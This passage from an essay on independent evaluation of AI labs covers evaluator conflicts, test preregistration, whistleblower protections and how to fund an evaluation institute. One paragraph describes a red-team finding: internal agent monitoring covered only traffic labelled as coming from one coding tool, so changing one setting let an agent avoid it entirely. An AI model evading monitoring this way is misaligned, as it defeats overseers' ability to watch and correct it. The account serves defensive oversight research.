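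An evaluator's other business ties to a lab can matter more than its fees. The September letter's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic's list of evaluators includes the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses. OpenAI reportedly considered buying another evaluator, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable research, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

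Evaluators' fear of not being invited back is the hardest pressure to remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, is unusually open about its compromises. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, let companies withdraw quietly, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful scientist might leave out weak claims even without this pressure. But nobody can say how many flattering claims of the same quality it kept.

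Transluce will face this pressure in early 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment that has broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates the terms of the fuller assessment.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes written access terms that last several years and state how renewal works. Its example of the opposite is Kenya, which got access by taking part in a joint government test of AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A longer term alone won't solve the problem, because the contract will still come up for renewal. An institute could ask for a three-year term in which the company must decide on renewal before it sees the final report. To leave early, the company should have to give six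 months' notice and a public reason.

### Why evaluators accept less than they ask for

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms well short of the letter's fifth condition, on access. The terms it has published include no protection against lawsuits or the loss of future access. Its decision is understandable, because outsiders could not review these internal tests at all before the pilot, and OpenAI could have asked somebody else if Transluce had refused.

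Evaluators acting alone will keep making this choice, so OpenAI has little reason to improve its offer. They would have more bargaining power if they all agreed to insist on a few minimum terms, as universities could do with company contracts. The right to disclose redactions and refusals would be a good start, because METR, Apollo and Transluce have each already won some form of it.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

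The letter's signatories want conditions like theirs to become enforceable standards, and point to AEF-1 as an example. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. It covers, for example, whether the company controls the evaluator, what access the company gave and what conflicts of interest the evaluator has. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each report. METR, Transluce and SecureBio (a non-profit that tests for biological risks) have begun to use the standard.

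In November Joe Bak-Coleman had argued that the Forum's members were too close to the AI industry. Some people involved in the project answered by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which goes through its loopholes:

- **Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.
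- **Rivals.** The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so. A competitor's shareholding only has to be disclosed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI.
- **Future access.** An evaluator can comply with every rule and still soften a report because it hopes to be invited back.
- **Donors.** AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors own stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

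He gives real examples of the first gap. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment of the company, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and someone who had consulted for OpenAI co-wrote a Transluce report on one of its models.

The evaluators can partly answer this criticism. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which an honest evaluator would take to include a job offer. Bak-Coleman objects that it has no specific question about job offers, but a list of minimum conditions can't cover everything, and the letter's signatories call for much more work on standards. None of Bak-Coleman's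 examples shows that anyone changed a finding.

Even so, he is right about the first two gaps, and they would be easy to close. The 48-month rule at *PNAS* requires authors to disclose a past job but not to give up research, so the shortage of skilled evaluators doesn't justify omitting it. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a company should stop evaluating that company until the talks end. For ties to rivals, AI evaluators could copy a rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. A panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

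Cooling-off periods have greater drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues want them for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on them among its protocols. A two-year ban on joining any frontier lab would make evaluation jobs much less attractive to young researchers. A ban on joining only the company they have just evaluated would remove the most obvious temptation and still let them work for several others.

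Better forms can't do much about friendships between evaluators and company staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous blogger Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR could reduce the problem by sending staff with no friends at a company to assess it, or by moving its office. An institute founded in another city would start with fewer such ties, but it would also have fewer chances to hear what the companies are doing.

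### Registering a test before running it

All these terms govern what an evaluator may publish about the tests it has run, but they don't stop anyone from running a test repeatedly and publishing the best result.

As in the earlier example of AI testing, a 50-trial test of a model that misbehaves in 10 percent of trials has about an 11 percent chance of showing two failures or fewer. If a lab repeats such a test ten times with small changes of wording that make no real difference, the chance that at least one test looks that good is

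1 − (1 − 0.112)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent. The lab can then publish that test, and every number in its report will be accurate.

Drug regulators and medical journals dealt with this problem by making researchers register a trial, and name its main measure, before they had results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a public body, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main measure. Only two of the 25 later trials (8 percent) did, after registration became standard.

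The comparison can't prove that most of the earlier successes were illusions. All the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. By then, heart patients were getting better routine care, including statins, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first.

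About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one, which does point towards registration as the explanation. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the data, they could have presented many of these trials as successes, and the success rate might have stayed close to the old one. Company money doesn't explain the change, since trials with some industry funding were no more likely to report a benefit. Scientists' hopes for their own treatments may have been enough to inflate the earlier success rate.

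AI evaluators could set up a similar registry without waiting for a law. Each entry would need:

- the model, its exact version, and settings such as the computing time per question
- the main question, the main measure and the result that would count as a failure
- the number of trials and the rule for stopping
- who pays, who supplies the access and what the company may remove from the report
- a date by which the evaluator will publish the result or explain why it can't

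A lab that reads a test plan in an AI registry before the test can train its model to pass, a problem that medical registries don't have. The evaluator can avoid this by registering only a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even one word of the plan would change the code. When the evaluator publishes the plan with the results, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the plan is the original. The Center for Open Science, which is working with Meta on data about teenagers, already runs a free registry where researchers can keep a plan private for a few years.

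Embedded evaluators also look for problems that nobody has predicted, and they can't register tests for these in advance. They should be free to explore, but they should label what they find as exploratory and then register a new test to confirm any important result.

A lab could still try a test privately ten times and register only the eleventh. An outside registry wouldn't show this, but an embedded evaluator could compare the registry with the lab's computing records and publish the number of unregistered tests. The labs would have to agree to that in the access contract, or a government or large customer would have to insist on it. Evaluators can start by registering their own tests. If METR registered 12 tests of a company's models and published the results of nine, readers would know to ask about the other three.

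### Legal rights and research without permission

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. American bank examiners, by contrast, get their powers from a statute, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't make them leave. Nuclear plants and meat producers also have to admit inspectors.

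AI law has begun to move in this direction. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should qualify. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety rules. But a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to prevent this. They also want a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees American companies' financial auditors.

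These laws help evaluators whom a company or regulator has picked. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers who meet its conditions can apply to a regulator for internal data on the risks these services create, and the company can't refuse simply because it dislikes the question. A similar right for frontier AI would suit an independent institute. But it would be slower than access by invitation, which sometimes lets evaluators follow up on a chance remark the same day. A company that has to hand over data may also supply only what the law requires.

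Much useful research needs no inside access, only protection for people who test products already on sale. One such protection is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. To be of much use, it has to stop a company from both suing them and closing their accounts. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue, and someone who studies a chatbot's medical advice may not count as a security researcher.

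Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers both create safe harbours. These would cover only people who follow established good practice, so that criminals can't claim to be researchers. A company's own promise is quicker to obtain, but the company can change its terms of service at any time. The promise should at least let researchers appeal an account suspension to somebody outside the company. The research on DuPont's Onco mice suggests that legal permission of this kind would be worth the trouble.

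### How much assurance a report gives

Reports will be based on access ranging from an ordinary customer account to months inside a company, yet they may look much alike at first glance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far the auditors had to rely on the company's word.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. No one was doing better than this in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important,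 which would require ways to check that the company had not hidden a model or altered its logs.

The proposal has many co-authors from organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in greater demand for auditors. Companies might also treat a level as a mark of safety, when it describes only the strength of the evidence, and an AAL-2 audit could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

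The levels would still help an institute negotiate. It could tell a lab that the terms on offer support only an AAL-1 report and that this rating will appear on the first page. Transluce's pilot, with its selected tests and its ban on results about internal models, would probably rate lower than METR's work at Anthropic. A reader who saw both ratings would know which report to trust more without comparing the contracts.

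## Protecting the researchers

Even when a contract gives an institute the right to publish whatever it finds, the researcher who signs the report may hope to work for the lab one day. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing shares. A survey by a commercial agency can't establish how common this silence is, but researchers in two well-documented cases had good reason for such fears.

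### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri treated patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Many of them need regular transfusions, which overload the body with iron, and the excess iron can fatally damage the heart. The standard drug for removing it had to be infused through a needle for hours at a time, most days of the week. Olivieri was testing deferiprone, which patients could take as a pill instead. Early results were good, and from 1993 the drug company Apotex sponsored her trials. One contract barred her from disclosing results without the company's consent until a year after the trial ended.

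In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board told her to warn the patients, but in May the company ended the Toronto trials and threatened to sue her if she told anybody about the risk. She warned her patients anyway. In early 1997 she found that the drug might also be scarring patients' livers, and she published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998.

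Neither the hospital nor the University of Toronto gave Olivieri effective legal support at first. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors, paid her lawyers. The university was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex at the time. In 1999 the university's president lobbied the Canadian government on the company's behalf, and he later apologised for doing so. A colleague sent anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, and denied it until DNA evidence identified him. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her clinical programme, then reinstated her within weeks after protests from scientists abroad.

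In 1998, the hospital's own review criticised Olivieri for failing to report the liver risk properly. The Canadian Association of University Teachers then commissioned an inquiry by three academics, Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie. They concluded in 2001 that she had met her ethical duties, that Apotex had acted wrongly, and that the hospital and university had failed to defend her academic freedom. They also found that the hospital's review had relied on false information. The association had taken Olivieri's side, but Ontario's medical regulator had not, and it also cleared her that year.

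These inquiries judged how people had behaved and didn't settle whether she was right about the drug. Other researchers disputed the liver finding. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and the FDA in 2011, both for patients whom the standard treatment did not suit or had not helped enough. Her patients were entitled to a warning even though experts could reasonably disagree about the risk.

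### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

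The three researchers answered in a four-page letter, in which they deny leaking and say they fear their dismissal will frighten colleagues into silence. Each has also given a separate account. Korbak says a manager told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

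Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the inquiry began after a September news article described the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and reportedly found that their chats with him used disappearing messages.

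Greenblatt's employer, like METR, had analysed the break-in at OpenAI's request, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. Disappearing messages on private phones are harder to defend as part of the job, though many people use them routinely. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a meeting room used by executives.

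The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers disclosed, to whom, or which rule it believes each of them broke. It is also unclear whether all three lost their jobs for the same reason, since Wang's account concerns an email inbox and Korbak's concerns METR. If the messages have disappeared, a court may never learn what they contained. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including whether it had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups.

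The employees who wrote the letter had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, the company signed a new agreement with METR in November. But other employees may still be afraid to talk to evaluators, whatever the real reason for the dismissals, because they can't tell what their colleagues did wrong. An access contract could reduce this fear by listing the channels through which staff may talk to evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for using them. If the lab dismissed an employee it had assigned to help with the evaluation, it should have to give the employee written reasons and let an agreed outside arbitrator review them.

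### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon avoided a fight over confidential information by resigning and giving his opinion. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems.

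Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, whose posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

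Anthropic's staff evidently have some freedom to criticise the company. But Hubinger is senior and hard to replace, and Anthropic's leaders have warned about extreme risks for years. A junior researcher who wanted to publish the results of a failed internal test would be in a weaker position. Coxon gave up stock options for his freedom, leaving two months before they would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

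### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. The three measures that deal most directly with AI differ in both respects.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection applies from August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
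| Who is protected | Lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
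| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | The company or a regulator, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

SB 53 gives employees some strong protections. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so an agent that deletes small businesses' files would fall far below the threshold.

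The California law also doesn't protect employees for talking to METR, Redwood or a journalist. Korbak and Balesni may well have been the kind of employees it covers. It could help them if OpenAI had punished them for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk, but not if OpenAI had dismissed them only for what they told outsiders.

The European rules cover more people and sometimes allow them to go public. They can do so, for example, if a regulator fails to act within the time limit, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports in November 2025. However, an engineer with a Californian contract and employer might struggle to enforce European protection against dismissal.

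Older laws fill a few gaps. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. Once a lab sells shares to the public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic lists its shares and then misleads investors about a failed safety test, an employee who reports this will have a clearer legal case than one who complains only that the test was badly designed.

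These laws do little for an independent institute's own staff. SB 53 protects employees of the labs, but a lab that dislikes an outside evaluator's report can decline to renew the evaluator's access.

### Publishing a disputed result

Most unwelcome findings don't reveal a crime. Suppose a researcher reports that a coding agent deletes customers' files in one job out of 10,000, and the lab's statistician replies that half of those customers had asked for the deletion. Both may be honest, and the lab has broken no law even if its statistician is wrong. The researcher needs the right to publish the result and argue about it, which whistleblower laws generally don't provide.

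When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He was not accusing it of a crime, so he had little to report to a regulator.

In English law, the Defamation Act 2013 prevents a company from winning a libel case over a statement in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed it first, unless the author acted with malice. AI evaluators usually publish on their own websites, where this defence does not apply. An institute that expects a company to sue could send its most contentious findings to a journal, but it might wait many months for a decision. Many American states let judges dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues at an early stage and make the losing company pay the legal costs. These rules protect researchers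 less against claims that they broke a confidentiality contract, which was the threat Olivieri faced.

An institute has to write most of the protection for its researchers into their employment contracts. It should promise not to discipline anyone for an honest result that turns out to be wrong, while keeping the power to dismiss people who invent data. If a lab disputes a finding, the institute can ask outsiders to repeat the analysis, as the Health Effects Institute did with the Harvard pollution study. The researcher should keep her post and budget during the reanalysis. The contract should also let her publish under her own name, with a disclaimer, if the director refuses to publish the result for the institute. Otherwise a nervous director could suppress it.

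### Job security and legal costs

Tenure is the strongest protection against dismissal, but few new institutes can afford to promise a job for life. A fixed term of seven years, with removal only for misconduct, would outlast most disputes. The institute would still need to set aside money for the salary, and a researcher in her sixth year would worry about renewal. Managers could also leave her in her post but take away her computers or assistants, as they could with the staff of an internal safety team.

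Junior and foreign staff are more exposed to commercial pressure. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An institute that hires from abroad should promise several months' notice on full pay and an immigration lawyer who represents the employee.

A legal defence fund protects researchers who are threatened with lawsuits. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued three scientists behind the blog Data Colada after they reported evidence of false data in her papers. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for their defence, and a judge dismissed the claims against them the following year. An unknown researcher, without Data Colada's many admirers, might not raise a tenth of that sum. The institute should therefore buy insurance or build up a fund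 before it publishes anything, and promise to cover people after they leave. Trustees from outside the institute should decide who gets help, because the institute may want to settle when the researcher does not. Even a successful defence can take years of a researcher's time away from science.

### Promises of silence

Confidentiality clauses stop people from revealing particular information, while non-disparagement clauses stop them from criticising a company at all, even using public facts. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry and released most former employees from them.

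The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that current and former OpenAI staff called on AI companies to let researchers raise risks with the public without fear of retaliation. An institute can easily keep non-disparagement clauses out of its own contracts. It also needs to ask every recruit from a lab what they have signed, because someone who has promised never to criticise a company can't honestly review its models.

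Some confidentiality is necessary, since labs won't keep sharing trade secrets with an evaluator that leaks them. After Olivieri's dispute with Apotex, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed not to accept contracts that would stop researchers from telling patients about risks. An AI institute could adopt a similar rule for risks to the public. Its contracts should also set an end date for each duty of confidentiality and allow researchers to report to a regulator despite that duty. The hardest disputes will be over what counts as a risk. Apotex denied that Olivieri had found one, so the contract should let an ethics board decide instead of the company.

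### Shares and waiting periods

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic with $4 million of its shares and joins an institute that pays her $250,000 a year. A report that lowers the share price by 5 percent would cost her $200,000, or nearly ten months' salary. The FDA deals with this problem by barring many of its employees, and their spouses and young children, from owning shares in the companies it regulates.

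Transluce keeps staff with a significant stake in a developer off evaluations of that developer. This rule is a good start, but a researcher with Anthropic shares could also gain from a damning report on a rival, as could Transluce's donors at Anthropic. The researcher should stay off evaluations of both Anthropic and its rivals until she has sold her shares.

Staff usually can't sell shares in a private company without its permission, and after a company goes public, its employees commonly have to wait about six months. An institute that requires recruits to sell their lab shares could therefore give them a year from the first date they are allowed to sell. A blind trust would not remove the conflict of interest if the researcher knew that it still held the same shares. A researcher who expects the share price to double may turn down a job that requires her to sell.

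Waiting periods are meant to limit the influence of researchers' loyalty to former employers and their hopes of future jobs. An institute can easily give a recruit other work for two years before letting her evaluate her old company. This may be hard for a small institute if half its staff came from the same lab.

Controlling where researchers go next is harder. California, where several of the labs and evaluators are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job after they leave. An institute there probably couldn't hold its staff to a promise not to join a lab for a year. It could still require them to report any approach from a lab within a few days, so that it can take them off work on that lab during the talks. US federal law already bars government employees from official work that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. When a researcher leaves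 for a lab, a colleague could recheck their last six months of work on that lab. This wouldn't prevent researchers from doing favours for a future employer, but it would make those favours riskier.

### What an institute has to pay

An institute can't match the labs' offers to the most sought-after researchers, but it can try to hire good people who would accept less in exchange for the freedom to publish. Scott Stern tested whether scientists make that trade in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Employers that let them pursue and publish their own research offered roughly a quarter less. Comparing offers to the same person is a good way to rule out differences in ability, but the salaries these biologists were offered were far closer together than those AI researchers choose between.

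Suppose a lab offers $340,000 in salary and $400,000 in shares a year, for a total of $740,000. Stern's gap of a quarter would reduce that to $555,000. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000, which is 74 percent less than the lab's offer. The institute has still hired people from the labs, so some people will accept a much larger gap than Stern's. Nobody has measured how many good candidates it loses.

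Raising the pay of 20 researchers from $300,000 to $555,000 would cost an extra $5.1 million a year, which would require another $127.5 million of endowment at a spending rate of 4 percent. But low pay affects who applies as well as how many. An institute that pays very little will attract people who already own lab shares and people so convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe that they would work for almost nothing. It may miss people it needs, such as a statistician with a mortgage and no strong views about AI.

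I would be wary of any salary so low that staff have to treat the institute as a stepping stone to a lab.

Pay should follow a public scale based on experience, so that a director can't punish a troublesome researcher with a smaller annual rise. Bonuses should never depend on keeping a lab's cooperation.

Scarce researchers inside the labs have also used their bargaining power to influence regulation. Curi reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators, and that the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its observations of its own technology drive its policy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best people.

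An institute could use researchers' bargaining power by encouraging those with several job offers to ask each lab, before they sign, whether it lets staff talk to outside evaluators and whether it will put that permission in the contract. A lab can easily refuse one candidate, but if it kept losing good candidates over this, it would have a commercial reason to agree.

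## Putting a design together and checking that it works

Imagine a new institute that spends $40 million a year, about four times as much as the Health Effects Institute. The new institute and its figures are made up, but the problems come from real cases. All sums are in today's dollars.

The institute spends $23.8 million a year on 68 researchers, an average of $350,000 each including taxes and benefits. It spends another $10.2 million on computing. The remaining $6 million pays for administration, insurance, legal defence and a small team that checks the institute's own work. The money comes from three funders, none of which can choose projects: one foundation gives $20 million a year (50 percent), another gives $12 million (30 percent), and a government research agency gives $8 million (20 percent).

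### How many funders it really has

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The same sum works for funders:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If an institute's funders all gave the same amount, the sum would be 1 divided by the number of funders. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so this institute's funding is as concentrated as if it had 2.6 equal funders.

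Now suppose that both foundations hold most of their wealth in shares of the same frontier lab. A report that hurt the lab would hurt both of them, so the institute should count them as one funder with an 80 percent share. The sum rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which corresponds to about 1.5 equal funders, although the accounts would still list three. If an unrelated fourth funder took over half of the largest foundation's contribution, the equivalent number would rise to about 2.5.

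Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a real evaluator. Transluce discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32 percent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6 percent. If each company's employees count as one funder, Transluce had the equivalent of about nine equal funders if the other 62 percent came from many tiny gifts, but only two if it came from a single donor. Publishing each large funder's share would let outsiders do the calculation.

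The calculation should cover only money. If a lab gave this institute free use of its models, worth $5 million a year, and the institute counted the lab as a fourth funder, the institute's score would improve from 2.6 to 3.2 even though it had become more dependent on a lab. The institute should list such gifts separately.

A pooled fund should also count as one funder, however many companies pay into it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together and supply the first money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one body provide both funding and accreditation. Under either plan, an evaluator might not have to ask a lab for its fee. But the institute could lose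 its funding and accreditation together if it fell out with a clearinghouse, so it should limit how much of its budget comes from there.

### Surviving the loss of a funder

If the institute needed two years to replace its largest funder, it would have to find $20 million in each of those years, so it would need a reserve of $40 million, a full year's budget. If it saved a tenth of its budget every year, building the reserve would take ten years. It would do better to ask the largest foundation for $40 million at the start.

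If both foundations left together, the gap would be $32 million a year and the reserve would last only 15 months. Covering two years would take $64 million. The larger reserve is needed because both funders hold shares in the same lab and so could leave at the same time. Whatever its size, the reserve should be in assets that have little to do with AI.

Spending cuts would help too. If the largest funder were the only one to leave and the institute cut its spending by $10 million, the same reserve would last four years. But the cuts would probably fall on junior staff and unpopular projects unless the board had decided in advance what to protect.

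To live wholly on an endowment, paying out 4 percent a year, the institute would need

$40 million ÷ 0.04 = $1 billion

If the institute spent a more cautious 3 percent of its endowment each year, it would need $1.33 billion. Few founders can raise that much, but $150 million, spent at 4 percent a year, would permanently cover the $6 million annual cost of shared services. The lawyers and the people who check the institute's work would then keep their jobs no matter which funder left.

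### Two arms with separate budgets

The institute has a research arm and an evaluation arm. The research arm gets 40 of the researchers and $6 million of computing, for a total of $20 million a year, paid as a seven-year block grant. Its scientists choose their own questions, work on models anyone can download and products anyone can buy, and sign no access agreements.

The evaluation arm gets the other 28 researchers and $4.2 million of computing, at a total cost of $14 million a year. It negotiates access to the labs and tests what outsiders can't see. In March 2026, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to evade the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic,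 so it avoided monitoring entirely. A researcher with an ordinary account could hardly have found this.

The main reason to separate the arms is confidentiality. Once someone has read a lab's training records, the lab could claim that any later paper they write on a similar subject uses its secrets. If the same people did both kinds of work, one access agreement could restrict everything the institute published. Separate legal entities would also make it harder for a lab to reach the research arm's money if it sued for breach of contract.

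Separation also limits the damage a lab can do by withdrawing access. The evaluators might have to stop work on that lab's unreleased models, but the 40 researchers in the other arm would lose nothing. Those researchers can criticise the lab without putting their colleagues' jobs at risk, as long as the access agreement doesn't let the lab punish one arm for what the other publishes.

Splitting the institute leaves the people with the most freedom knowing the least about the strongest models. The evaluation arm can share research questions without revealing secrets. After the METR test, for instance, it could have suggested that the research arm study how monitoring systems identify the traffic they are supposed to watch. Researchers could also move between the arms after six months on neutral work. The institute will still lose some useful conversations, and one with only ten staff is probably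 too small to split.

### The clauses to negotiate

The table combines terms for funders and labs. Several come from Charnock and colleagues' proposals and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

| Subject | Require | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' money | Payment two years ahead, to the institute as a whole | A yearly audit of the accounts | A say over any project, even one the funder pays for separately |
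| Questions | A fifth of the evaluators' time for questions they choose on site | Topics that the lab suggests | A list of forbidden subjects |
| Access | What the lab's own senior risk staff have, with written reasons for any refusal | Company laptops, background checks and activity logs | Company control over the evaluators' notes |
| Length | A right to extend the work if something unexpected turns up | An agreed maximum | Visits only when the lab finds them convenient |
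| Redaction | A 14-day limit, and a list of facts the lab can't remove | Removal of trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details | Removal of a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | A right to describe the access, the refusals and the redactions | A delay of up to 90 days for a specific security flaw | Approval of the report by the lab |
| Disagreements | A right to say where evaluators differ from each other and from the lab's staff | The lab's reply, printed in the report | A joint statement that both sides must approve |
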